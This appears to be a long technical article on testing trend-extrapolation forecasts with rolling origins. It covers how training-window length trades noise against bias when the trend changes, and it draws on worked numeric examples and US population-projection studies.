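# Rolling-origin tests of trend forecasts: training-window length and unexpected changes of trend

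## How a forecast is tested on data it has not seen

An extrapolative forecast uses only the past values of a series and continues their pattern. A demographer who adds the average growth of the last twenty years to today's population is extrapolating, and so is an engineer who extends the downward trend in battery prices. This method doesn't require a theory of why the series changes, but it does assume that the pattern will last.

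Anyone with a long enough record can check how well such a method would have done. The tester picks a past date, hides all later data, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. The chosen date is the forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecaster may use. The forecast horizon, h, is the distance from the origin to the target date, and the hidden observations are the held-out data. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the tester moves the origin forward step by step, makes a new forecast each time and scores it on later data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) traces an early description of this kind of evaluation to 1972.

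### Ten points by hand

An example series has ten yearly values: 20, 22, 28, 29, 34, 34, 38, 40, 45, 49. They come from a straight line that rises by 3 a year, plus disturbances of at most 2 in either direction, though a forecaster would not know that. One of the simplest trend forecasts adds the average yearly change over the training window to the latest value. The training window is the stretch of past data to which the forecaster fits the method, and demographers call it the base period. For a window of w points, the average change is the last value minus the first, divided by w − 1.

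The test starts with the origin at year 4. The four known points run from 20 to 29, so the average change is 9/3 = 3 and the forecast for year 5 is 32. The actual value is 34, so the error, actual minus forecast, is +2.

Now move the origin to year 5, and a choice appears. An expanding window keeps its first date and grows: it holds five points, from 20 to 34, which gives an average change of 3.5 and a forecast of 37.5. A fixed window keeps its length, four points in this case, and drops the 20 as it takes in the 34. Its points run from 22 to 34, the average change is 4, and the forecast is 38. Year 6 brings 34 again, so both forecasts are too high. The remaining origins go the same way:

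| Origin | Actual, next year | Expanding: training points | Forecast | Error | Fixed: training points | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 34 | years 1–4 | 32.0 | +2.0 | years 1–4 | 32.0 | +2.0 |
| Year 5 | 34 | years 1–5 | 37.5 | −3.5 | years 2–5 | 38.0 | −4.0 |
| Year 6 | 38 | years 1–6 | 36.8 | +1.2 | years 3–6 | 36.0 | +2.0 |
| Year 7 | 40 | years 1–7 | 41.0 | −1.0 | years 4–7 | 41.0 | −1.0 |
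| Year 8 | 45 | years 1–8 | 42.9 | +2.1 | years 5–8 | 42.0 | +3.0 |
| Year 9 | 49 | years 1–9 | 48.1 | +0.9 | years 6–9 | 48.7 | +0.3 |

(Economists often say "recursive" for the expanding window and "rolling" for the fixed one. The origin rolls in both.)

The expanding window does a little better overall because its slope estimates are steadier. Its estimates of the yearly change stay between 2.8 and 3.5, while those of the four-point window range from 2 to 4, since a single odd value at either end moves them a lot. Statisticians call the part of forecast error that comes from noise in the fitting data variance. The other part, bias, is systematic error, such as a slope that is always too low. A long window reduces variance, but if the true slope has changed within the window, the years before the change add bias.

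If the tester had used only year 9 as the origin, the fixed window would have won, by 0.3 to 0.9. At year 5, a forecast of no growth would have been perfect, and a tester who used only that origin might have concluded that the series had no trend worth extending. In real data, outliers and level shifts can also make a poor model beat a better one at a single origin, according to the R Project's guide to ro(), a rolling-origin function for the statistical language R. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000), the standard review of how to design these tests, recommends rolling origins and several test periods for individual series.

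### Why a good fit proves little

A method can fit all the data closely and still forecast badly, because a flexible enough curve can closely fit any series. Checking the fit is therefore no substitute for testing forecasts, although it is less work. A cubic passes exactly through the first four points of the series, but its forecast for year 5 is 16, and the actual value was 34. Another cubic passes exactly through years 2 to 5, but its forecast for year 6 is 52, and the actual value was again 34. Both curves overfit the data, meaning that they fit the disturbances along with the trend.

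Even a method with one parameter looks more accurate when it is tested on the data used to fit it. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* point out that the "fitted values" software prints are often not true forecasts, because the software has estimated the parameters on all the data. Over the full ten years, the average yearly change is 29/9, or about 3.2. Using that slope for every year from 5 to 10 gives an average miss of 1.59, compared with 1.79 for the expanding-window forecasts, which used only earlier data. The gap is small for one slope and ten points, but it widens as the method gets more flexible.

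A forecaster can also use the test to choose a method. *Sliding simulation* describes a procedure that runs several methods in parallel, chooses among them by their accuracy on held-out data, and may choose a different one for each horizon. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest, the procedure beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complained that economists were comparing models with a test he had co-invented for comparing forecasts. He thought methods that use the full sample were simpler and more compelling for that purpose. His objection is strong when the aim is to find which model describes the data best, because held-out points cannot be used for estimation, but much weaker when the aim is to measure how wrong last decade's forecasts would have been.

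### Measuring the error

Write e for each error and n for the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error, MAE, is the average size of the errors with their signs removed:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The root mean square error, RMSE, squares the errors first, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Squaring makes one miss of 4 add as much to the sum as four misses of 2, so RMSE suits a user for whom large misses are disproportionately harmful. The best forecast also depends on the measure, and is the mean of the possible outcomes for RMSE and their median for MAE.

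Both measures are in the units of the series, so a tester cannot average them across, say, a city's population and a country's. The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual value before averaging. It works only for series that stay well above zero, because a small error becomes a very large percentage when the actual value is near zero.

The other way to remove the units is to compare the method with a very simple one, usually the "no change" or naive forecast, which takes the latest value as the forecast for every future date. No method can beat this forecast, except by luck, on a random walk, a series whose every step is pure chance. Hewamalage and colleagues note that stock prices and wind speeds come close to that. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye, because a no-change forecast renewed at every step is just the series shifted one place to the right,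 and on a chart it seems to track the data closely.

A method's relative error is its MAE divided by the MAE of the no-change forecast on the same dates. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the no-change forecast. A common variant, the mean absolute scaled error, divides instead by the average size of the one-step changes in the training data. In the ten-point example, the first four values change by 2, 6 and 1, so the divisor would be 3.

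| One-step forecasts, six origins | Expanding | Fixed, four points | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.79 | 2.06 | 3.33 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 4.7% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| RMSE | 2.00 | 2.38 | 3.79 |
| MAE relative to no change | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

None of the no-change errors is negative, so their mean, which measures bias, equals their MAE. The six forecasts provide little evidence of a difference between the two windows, but more convincing evidence of a difference between either window and the no-change forecast.

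### Choices the tester has to make

A later first origin gives the method more data to learn from but leaves fewer dates to test. The origin often moves forward one observation at a time, though a tester may use a longer step, such as a year in a monthly series if the real forecaster reports once a year. The function in the R Project's *Time series cross-validation* expands the training window unless the user sets its length.

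When new data arrive, the tester can either recalibrate, which in Tashman's terms means estimating the method's parameters again at every origin, or update, which means adding the new values but keeping the old parameters. A tester who estimated the slope at year 4 and kept it would have added 3 every year and finished with an MAE of 1.67, better than either window in the table, but only because the first four points happened to give exactly the true slope. Tashman recommended recalibration. Refitting large models can take a lot of computing, and Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, found on two big collections of retail sales data that retraining less often saved much of it with minimal loss of accuracy. Refitting a line to one short series takes almost no computing, and skipping it can make it hard to tell whether errors come from a bad window or an outdated estimate.

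The longest horizon tested should match how far ahead the forecast will be used. Accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to accuracy many steps ahead, because short-lived fluctuations dominate at first and the trend matters more as the horizon lengthens. Each horizon therefore needs its own score, since a single average would combine different forecasting problems.

### Four traps

Longer horizons have fewer origins. Ten points with a first origin at year 4 allow six one-step forecasts, four three-step forecasts and one six-step forecast. In the example, the expanding window's MAE is 1.8 at one step and 2.6 at four steps, then drops to about 1.8 at five. That drop is not good evidence that the method is more accurate at five steps, because the figure averages only two forecasts. One remedy is to use the same origins for every horizon. In the R Project guide's example of a 25-point series,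 origins 15 to 22 give eight forecasts at each of three horizons, whereas origins 17 to 24 give eight, seven and six. The second option saves data, but its horizons cover slightly different periods.

**Overlapping errors are correlated.** Three-year forecasts from year 4 and year 5 both cover years 6 and 7, so an unexpected change in either year affects both errors. In general, h-step forecasts from consecutive origins share h − 1 steps. The example has four three-year forecasts, but at most two of them do not overlap. Even twenty overlapping errors in the same direction may result from a single event.

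This matters most when testing whether one method's advantage is statistically significant. The usual test, named after Diebold and Mariano, divides the average difference in loss by an estimate of its sampling error, and correlation makes that estimate unreliable in short samples. In simulations, Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, found that traditional versions of the test give significant results far too often. They also compared 40 quarters of real forecasts of American output growth with a no-change forecast. The difference was significant under three standard versions of the test, but not under four versions that better guard against false positives in short samples. These forecasts were for the current quarter and did not overlap, so a short record is a problem even at short horizons.

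Statistical offices publish a first estimate and then correct it, sometimes for years, so a tester who uses today's figures to simulate a forecast made in 1995 is fitting the method to numbers that nobody had then. The measured error also depends on which release the forecasts are compared with. Shin and Schor recomputed the errors of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel, for current-quarter output growth in 1985–2007. The RMSE of the same forecasts was 1.40 against the first release and 1.69 against the figures published one quarter later. A careful test therefore fits the method to the data as they stood at each origin, and its designer decides beforehand which release will count as the truth.

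Forecasters can also cause leakage themselves by smoothing the whole series before splitting it, because each smoothed value near the origin then depends partly on data from after the origin.

**With an expanding window, later forecasts also use more data, so the effect of window length is mixed with the effect of date.** In the example, the expanding window's average miss falls from 2.2 over the first three origins to 1.3 over the last three. Most of that gain came from the later years being easier to forecast, since the fixed window, which has four points throughout, also improves, from 2.7 to 1.4. To learn how window length affects the error, the tester has to compare different lengths at the same origin, then repeat the comparison across origins. Another response to the unequal windows is to weight the errors unequally in the final score, and Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2015) proposed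 a framework for this in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*.

### When ordinary cross-validation will do

K-fold cross-validation is the standard test in most of machine learning. The tester shuffles the data, splits them into K parts, fits the model to all but one part and scores it on the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. This uses the data efficiently, but with a time series it also means training the model on data from after the period it predicts, such as using 2015 and 2017 to predict 2016.

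*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary cross-validation works for purely autoregressive models, which predict the next value from a set number of preceding ones, provided that the model's errors are uncorrelated. The result covers stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. A series with a trend is not stationary until the trend is removed.

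Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real series. They made each estimate from the first 70% of a series and compared it with the model's actual error on the last 30%. Ordinary cross-validation came closest on average for the 31 stationary series. For the 31 non-stationary series it was among the worst, and the best methods kept the data in order, with either a single split or repeated splits at random origins. Cross-validation also tended to underestimate the models' errors. The journal version extended the comparison to 174 series and again favoured repeated splits in time order for the non-stationary ones. Rolling origins are therefore the safer choice for testing forecasts that extend a trend.

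### Trend breaks, level shifts and temporary disturbances

Series depart from their old pattern in different ways, and the differences matter for what a forecaster should do next. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of growth. A level shift is a lasting jump that leaves the rate of growth unchanged. After a temporary disturbance the series returns to its old path. In each row below the series rises by 3 a year until year 4, and something happens in year 5:

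| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 |
| Trend break | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 26 | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| Level shift | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 |
| Temporary disturbance | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 26 | 35 | 38 | 41 |

A forecast that extends the old trend from year 4 is too high by 6 in year 5 in all three cases. With the trend break, the error grows to 12, 18 and 24 over the next three years. With the level shift it stays at 6, and with the disturbance it falls to zero.

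Up to the end of year 5, however, the three series are identical, so no extrapolative method can tell them apart at that origin, because it uses only past values. In this table, one more year of data is enough to distinguish them. In real data, which contain noise, it can take much longer, and in the meantime a line fitted across the break has a slope that matches neither period's trend.

A rolling-origin test can measure how well a method handles breaks within the record, but not how well it will handle a later one. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that if the record is smooth and an abrupt change lies ahead, every way of splitting the data fails, and even a rolling-origin test will grossly underestimate the future error.

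## A worked example: a straight-line trend whose slope changes

The ten-point example measured the trend from only the first and last values in each window. A least-squares line uses every point and is the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the data. A forecaster who fits this line to the last w points and extends it h periods past the origin can calculate the expected error exactly, including how much of it comes from the choice of window.

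Suppose a series has been rising by 3 per period and, from some date on, rises by 4. Each observation also contains a random disturbance with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The disturbances are independent and each is gone by the next period. (In many real series shocks persist and accumulate, which adds to the error at long horizons.)

### Where the error comes from

A least-squares line always passes through the average value at the middle of the window, so the forecast has two parts:

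forecast = average of the window + fitted slope × distance from the middle of the window to the target date

The last point in the window lies (w − 1)/2 periods after the middle, and the target lies h periods after the last point. For a five-point window and a ten-step forecast, the target is 2 + 10 = 12 periods after the middle.

Even if the trend never changes, noise enters the forecast error in three places. The target observation has its own disturbance, with variance σ², which more past data cannot reduce. The average of the window has an error with variance σ²/w. The fitted slope has an error with variance σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from the middle of the window. For five points those distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. For w consecutive dates the sum is w(w² − 1)/12.

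An error in the slope moves the forecast by that error times the distance to the target, so its variance counts distance squared times. The three errors are uncorrelated, which means that their variances simply add. If the trend has changed, there is also a bias. The mean square error, whose square root is the RMSE, is therefore:

MSE = bias² + σ² × [1 + 1/w + 12(h + (w − 1)/2)² / (w(w² − 1))]

Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) derives the expression in square brackets for any set of dates. The form used here is for evenly spaced dates.

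The last term in the brackets matters most for trend forecasts. With σ = 2 and a five-point window, the estimated slope has a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.63 per period, against a true slope of 3 or 4. One step ahead, the distance from the middle of the window is 3, and the slope error contributes about 1.9 to the forecast error. Ten steps ahead, the distance is 12 and the contribution is about 7.6. The slope error accounts for 43% of the mean square error at one step and 92% at ten.

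Doubling the training window halves the variance of the average but cuts the variance of the estimated slope to about an eighth, because the extra points also lie further from the middle of the window. With twenty points, the standard error of the slope is only 0.08.

A short window also leaves little data for estimating σ. If a forecaster knew that σ was 2, a 95% range for the ten-step forecast from five points would be about ±15.5. If the forecaster instead estimated σ from the scatter of the same five points and got exactly 2, the standard allowance for uncertainty in that estimate would widen the range to about ±25.

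### Five points after the change

The slope now rises from 3 to 4, and five new points arrive. Without noise, the last ten values would be 38, 41, 44, 47, 50, 54, 58, 62, 66 and 70. A line fitted to all ten has a slope of 3.58, so it reflects 58% of the change. At the latest point, the line is at 69.1 instead of 70. It forecasts 72.7 for the next period, compared with 74 on the new trend, and 104.8 for ten periods ahead, compared with 110. The forecasts are therefore biased low by 1.3 at one step and 5.2 at ten.

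A twenty-point window does worse, because fifteen of its points come from the old trend. Its slope is 3.18, its ten-step forecast is 99.3 and its bias is 10.7. A five-point window contains only new data and has no bias, but its slope is the noisiest. The formula combines the two kinds of error:

| RMSE | h = 1: 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | h = 10: 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
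| Slope change, σ = 2 | 2.90 | 2.76 | 3.98 | 7.90 | 6.41 | 10.96 |
| Slope change, σ = 1 | 1.45 | 1.80 | 3.49 | 3.95 | 5.49 | 10.73 |
| No change, σ = 2 | 2.90 | 2.42 | 2.21 | 7.90 | 3.82 | 2.55 |

With σ = 2, the ten-point window has a smaller error than the five-point one at both horizons, even though half of its data are out of date. With σ = 1, the five-point window is better, because the bias is the same but there is less noise for the extra points to average out. When the slope has not changed (bottom row), using five points instead of twenty roughly triples the error at ten steps.

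Of all possible window lengths, the best is eight points for σ = 2 and seven for σ = 1, at both horizons. With σ = 4 it is ten. A six-point window is also unbiased, because the last observation before the change lies on both lines. So even with σ = 1, the best window includes one point that belongs only to the old trend. With σ = 2, the eight-point window has an RMSE of 5.39 at ten steps, compared with 7.90 for the five-point window.

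Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that discarding all the data from before a break often makes forecasts less accurate. In the regressions they studied, extending the window further back past a break never reduces the squared bias, but it does reduce the variance unless the old data were noisier than the new. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when few new points have arrived and when noise increased at the break. Their proof requires that the disturbances do not influence the explanatory variables, which is often false in economics but true of a trend line, whose only explanatory variable is the date. They also advised a minimum window of two or three times the number of unknown parameters, or four to six points for a line, which has two parameters.

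Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, worked out how large a break must be before dropping the old data improves the forecast. In the worked example, the five-point and ten-point windows are equally accurate one step ahead when the slope change is 0.60 times σ, and ten steps ahead when it is 0.67 times σ. The two cases in the table, with ratios of 0.5 and 1, are below and above both of these values. A break can therefore be real, and even statistically detectable, but too small to justify the shorter window.

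The same trade-off applies to models other than straight lines. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of several kinds of model, including neural networks, fitted to a window that spans one break. One term in the limit shrinks as the window grows, and the other rises with the square of the share of the window that predates the break. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the same pattern in estimates of a changing link between inflation and economic activity in a simulated economy. Estimates from 40 observations were erratic and those from 160 were smooth but lagged far behind the changes, while 80 gave the smallest error of the three. Methods that choose the window from the data are designed to find this middle length without being given the size or date of the break.

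### When the break comes after the origin

Now suppose the forecaster has no points from the new trend instead of five. The last observed value is 50, and the slope changes immediately afterwards. Every window contains only old data, so every fitted slope is 3, apart from noise. The forecast for the next period is 53 and the outcome is 54. The forecast for ten periods ahead is 80 and the outcome is 90.

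The bias is h times the change in slope. If the break comes j periods after the origin, the bias is (h − j) times the change. In both cases, the bias doesn't depend on the window length w. A longer window makes the estimate of the old slope more precise, but no window contains any information about the new slope.

With a longer horizon, forecasts from more origins also miss the same break. A one-step forecast misses a slope change only if its origin is the last point before the change. A ten-step forecast misses it from that origin and from each of the nine before it, with biases of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 times the slope change.

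If the chance of a break is 5% in each period, a one-step forecast has a 5% chance of covering a break. The chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a ten-step forecast and 64% over a twenty-step forecast. A test with twenty one-step forecasts would include, on average, only one that covered a break.

A constant chance of a break in each period is a simplification. Xu and Perron (2024), in *Forecasting in the presence of in-sample and out-of-sample breaks*, started from such a process and then modified it to make future changes partly forecastable. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, estimated the chance of a new break from how long past trends or levels had lasted, and the likely size of the change from how much they had differed. They then averaged the forecasts over all possible break dates. This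 method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored future breaks, particularly at long horizons. Such a method can give a wider and more realistic range of outcomes, but it cannot predict that the slope is about to rise from 3 to 4.

### Recovering from a break

A method survives a break well if its forecasts are not too far wrong when the break comes after the origin, and it recovers well if forecasts made after the break soon become accurate again. *Forecasting with breaks* makes the same distinction, between breaks that come after a forecaster announces a forecast and breaks already in the data. Window length strongly affects recovery but, as the bias formula shows, has almost no effect on survival.

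The table follows the ten-step forecast through the same break, with σ = 2, as new points arrive.

| Points seen since the break | RMSE, 5-point window | 10-point window | 20-point window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.74 | 10.70 | 10.32 |
| 2 | 9.57 | 10.24 | 11.33 |
| 3 | 8.20 | 9.19 | 11.43 |
| 5 | 7.90 | 6.41 | 10.96 |
| 10 | 7.90 | 3.82 | 7.23 |
| 15 | 7.90 | 3.82 | 3.23 |
| 20 | 7.90 | 3.82 | 2.55 |

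At the break, the twenty-point window is the most accurate, because all three windows have the same bias of 10 and the longest has the least noise. Two points later, the ranking has reversed. The five-point window has the smallest error for a few periods, then the ten-point window does, and the twenty-point window becomes the most accurate again about fourteen points after the break.

The twenty-point window's forecast error grows before it shrinks, because the fitted line is at first too slow to adjust to the new trend. After three new points, the fitted slope has picked up only 8% of the change, while the target date has moved three periods further along the new trend.

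A forecaster who knew the date of the break could switch to a better window immediately, but otherwise the break must first be detected in the data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, used simulations to measure how long detection takes. They generated series with 80 points on the old trend, changed the slope, and tested at the 1% level whether each new observation was too far from the old line to be noise. When the slope change was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, the test detected it at the first new point more than 90% of the time. When the change was at least twice the standard deviation, detection took two points.

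In both cases the series had moved about four standard deviations from the old line. By that threshold, the break in the worked example would take four points to detect reliably with σ = 1 and eight with σ = 2. With σ = 2, a test on the fifth point alone would miss the break slightly more than half the time. The forecaster would therefore often not know that there was a post-break window to use, although the ten-point window would be the better choice anyway.

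When the simulated trend had not changed, adding a new slope because of a false alarm made the forecasts less accurate. The loss was largest when only one observation supported the new slope, and a small loss remained with four. The alternative is to wait for several growing errors in the same direction, which are a sign of a trend break. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) used this sign to update forecasts after just two or three periods. Their example was British money demand after a 1984 change in the law.

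The paper on large forecast errors gives a more recent example, using British consumer prices. Castle and colleagues worked through 2021 to 2024 month by month, using only the data up to each origin. Prices began to rise faster in the spring of 2021, again that autumn, and again in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each time, the existing trend produced one or two large errors before the researchers fitted a new one. The trend fitted after the third break remained accurate for well over a year. Its forecasts of the price level up to September 2023 had an RMSE of 0.47%, and they followed inflation past its peak and down again. The trend changed again in October 2023, and the forecast failed.

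This is good evidence that the method recovers quickly after a break, although the researchers already knew how the period had turned out. It is not evidence that the method can withstand a break, because its forecasts missed all four breaks that occurred in three years.

### What the two problems cost

How much a forecaster should care about each problem depends on how often breaks come. Suppose that in every period there is a 5% chance that the slope changes by 1, up or down with equal probability, and let σ = 2 as before. Averaged over all origins, the mean square error then has three parts:

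| Horizon and window | Noise | Breaks inside the window | Breaks after the origin | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1, 5 points | 8.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.93 |
| h = 1, 10 points | 5.87 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 2.58 |
| h = 1, 20 points | 4.86 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 3.14 |
| h = 10, 5 points | 62.40 | 5.23 | 19.25 | 9.32 |
| h = 10, 10 points | 14.59 | 17.59 | 19.25 | 7.17 |
| h = 10, 20 points | 6.49 | 52.54 | 19.25 | 8.85 |

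At one step, breaks after the origin hardly matter, and the forecaster has to balance noise against old data. At ten steps, these breaks contribute 19.25 to the mean square error, or 37% of the total for the best window in the table. This figure is the sum of the squares of the ten possible biases, 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385, multiplied by 5%. Even a forecaster who knew the current level and slope exactly would have an RMSE of 4.82 at this horizon, because of future breaks and the noise in the target.

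Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, liken fast-adapting methods to insurance. These methods have a higher error variance when there are no breaks, but they help after a break, when forecasts from an unadapted model would stay biased. Whether they are worth using depends on how often shifts happen and how large they are.

At ten steps ahead, the ten-point window adds 8.1 to the mean square error at every origin, compared with the twenty-point window, because its forecasts are noisier. It also reduces the total squared error by about 699 while the forecasts recover from each break. The shorter window is therefore better overall if breaks of this size come more often than about once in 86 periods. Going from ten points to five adds 47.8 at every origin and saves only 247 per break, so breaks would have to come about every five periods to justify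 it. Shortening the window reduces error only during the recovery, and the forecasts made at the ten origins before each break add 385 to the total squared error with any of the three windows.

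## United States population projections: how many years of past growth to use

Demographers have tested the choice of training window more directly than most forecasters. The United States has taken a census every ten years since 1790, and the results cover each state and about 3,000 counties, so a researcher can test one method from several origins in thousands of places. Demographers call the forecast origin the launch year and the training window the base period. Most of the methods they tested use only the first and last populations in the base period.

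### Five simple methods

The linear method is the rule from the ten-point example. With a base period of y years and a horizon of h years:

forecast = latest population + (h / y) × (latest population − first population)

The exponential method continues the average percentage growth instead, so the yearly gain gets larger as the population does.

Three other methods calculate a county's or state's population from the nation's, so they require a national projection first. The share-of-growth method gives the place the same share of national growth in the future as it had in the past. Shift-share extends the past change in the place's share of the national population, and constant share holds that share at its latest value.

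Suppose that the nation grew from 200 to 220 million in ten years and that its projected population twenty years later is 263.1 million. One county grew from 20,000 to 30,000 in the same ten years, and another shrank from 20,000 to 17,000. The five methods give these twenty-year forecasts:

| Method | Growing county | Shrinking county |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50,000 | 11,000 |
| Exponential | 67,500 | 12,300 |
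| Share of growth | 51,600 | 10,500 |
| Shift-share | 55,000 | 8,400 |
| Constant share | 35,900 | 20,300 |

The exponential method gives the highest forecast for the growing county. Shift-share gives the lowest for the shrinking county because it continues the decline in that county's share of a growing national population.

### Ten years, twenty years or more

Smith and Sincich (1990), in *The Relationship between the Length of the Base Period and Population Forecast Errors*, tested forecasts for US states at horizons of ten to thirty years, using data going back to 1900. Rayer (2004) reports in *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections* that they found lengthening the base period up to ten years improved accuracy, but lengthening it further had little effect. Shorter base periods reduced accuracy most at long horizons.

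Keyfitz (1981), in *The Limits of Population Forecasting*, found that exponential extrapolations of national populations had larger errors than the more complex projections of professional demographers. Smith and Sincich (1992), in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*, objected that Keyfitz had tested one simple method from one launch year, 1955, with a five-year base period. In their earlier study, they had found that forecasts from five-year base periods were less accurate than those from ten or twenty years.

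The factor h / y in the linear formula helps explain both results. Suppose a new factory brings a one-time influx of 1,000 people to a county shortly before the launch year. The linear method treats this growth as part of the trend, so a twenty-year forecast adds another 4,000 people with a five-year base period, 2,000 with ten years, 1,000 with twenty and 667 with thirty. Lengthening the base period from five years to ten therefore reduces the error by 2,000 people, while lengthening it from twenty to thirty reduces it by only 333. The thirty-year period also includes growth from decades earlier, which may have had different causes.

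*Population Forecast Errors* (Rayer 2008), the largest test of base periods, used the 2,482 American counties (79% of the total) whose boundaries had not changed significantly between 1900 and 2000. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors for the target years 1960 to 2000. Every combination of horizon and base period has the same five target years, so differences between base periods do not come from testing them on different decades.

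| Method and horizon | 10-year base | 20-year base | 30-year base | Average of the three forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 years | 10.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Linear, 20 years | 20.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| Linear, 30 years | 32.8% | 30.6% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Exponential, 10 years | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Exponential, 20 years | 23.7% | 22.7% | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| Exponential, 30 years | 4,489% | 57.7% | 70.7% | 1,537% |

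For the linear method, the choice of base period changes the error by at most about two percentage points. Twenty years is slightly more accurate than ten or thirty at every horizon, which counts against a common recommendation to make the base period as long as the horizon. Averaging the linear forecasts from the three base periods is slightly more accurate still. The 2004 paper extended the comparison to base periods of forty and fifty years and found almost no further improvement.

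The figure of 4,489% comes from a small number of counties with extreme growth. If a county triples in one decade and the exponential method uses only that decade, the method projects 27-fold growth over the next three. Adding a second decade to the base period usually lowers the growth rate, because few places triple twice in a row. The typical county hardly benefits. In the 2004 paper, the median error of the exponential method at thirty years falls only from 25.3% to 23.9%. The main benefit of a longer base period is therefore protection against a few absurd forecasts, which have little effect on the median.

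### Where a longer base period helped, and where it hurt

Smith and Sincich found a similar exception in 1990. For forecasts of fast-growing states twenty to thirty years ahead, the exponential and shift-share methods had considerably smaller errors with a twenty-year base period than with a ten-year one. The longer base period also reduced the methods' tendency to forecast too high.

Beaumont and Isserman reported in 1987 that the effect of using more years of past data depends on the projection method. In their state projections, using four decades of data instead of one made the exponential method more accurate and the linear method less accurate. They recommended choosing the method and the base period together, allowing for the tendency of unusual growth to return towards the average.

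Smith and Tayman (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Forecasts*, found a similar split with more elaborate time-series models. They made 720 forecasts for Florida, Maine, Ohio and Wyoming, from launch years 1950, 1960 and 1970, with base periods of ten to fifty years. Two of their models extend the yearly growth in roughly a straight line. The other two also extend changes in that growth, so their forecasts can curve. For one of the curved models, the average error at thirty years fell from 56.0% with a ten-year base period to 20.2% with a fifty-year one. The comparable straight-line model's error rose from 15.9% to 18.6%. The curved model was therefore less accurate with fifty years of data than the straight-line model was with ten.

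Most of the rise in error for the straight-line models came from Florida, which added 2.3 million people between 1900 and 1950 and 13.2 million between 1950 and 2000. At a twenty-year horizon, one straight-line model's average error for Florida was 18.1% with a ten-year base period and 33.1% with a fifty-year one. All of these forecasts were too low. In Maine, where growth was slow and fairly steady, the same model's error fell from 7.9% with ten years of data to 4.5% with thirty. With only three launch years per state, these results only illustrate how old data can add bias, as in Florida, and how extra data can reduce noise, as in Maine.

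The long base periods also made the straight-line models' forecast ranges too narrow. Smith and Tayman calculated a 68% range around each forecast, which should contain the true population about eight times out of twelve. For forecasts twenty years ahead, the average half-width of one model's range shrank from 14.3% of the forecast with ten years of data to 8.9% with fifty, while its average error rose from 13.7% to 15.8%. The ranges contained five of the twelve true populations with ten years of data and two with fifty. More data made the estimate of past growth more precise, but the model could not allow for future growth that differed from the past.

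### Error and horizon

In the worked example, the slope error had a larger effect the further ahead the forecast went, and these records show much the same pattern at a larger scale. Smith and Sincich (1992) forecast the populations of all fifty states from five launch years between 1955 and 1980, using ten-year base periods for the simple methods. They compared these forecasts with the Census Bureau's state projections, which treat births, deaths and migration separately for each age group.

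| Mean absolute percentage error, states | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Exponential | 3.9% | 7.0% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Share of growth | 3.6% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Census Bureau | 3.7% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The linear method's error grows by a little over half a percentage point per year of horizon, and by about one point per year for counties. A roughly linear increase would be expected if growth after the launch year differs from past growth by a steady amount, because the difference accumulates each year. However, the twenty-year figures come from only three launch years, compared with five for the five-year figures, so the exact shape deserves little weight.

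The Census Bureau figures are averages of several series with different assumptions, because the Bureau did not name one of them as its forecast. The extra detail did not make the totals more accurate. The detailed work is still worth doing because some planners need to know how many children or pensioners a state will have, and they cannot get that from a linear extrapolation.

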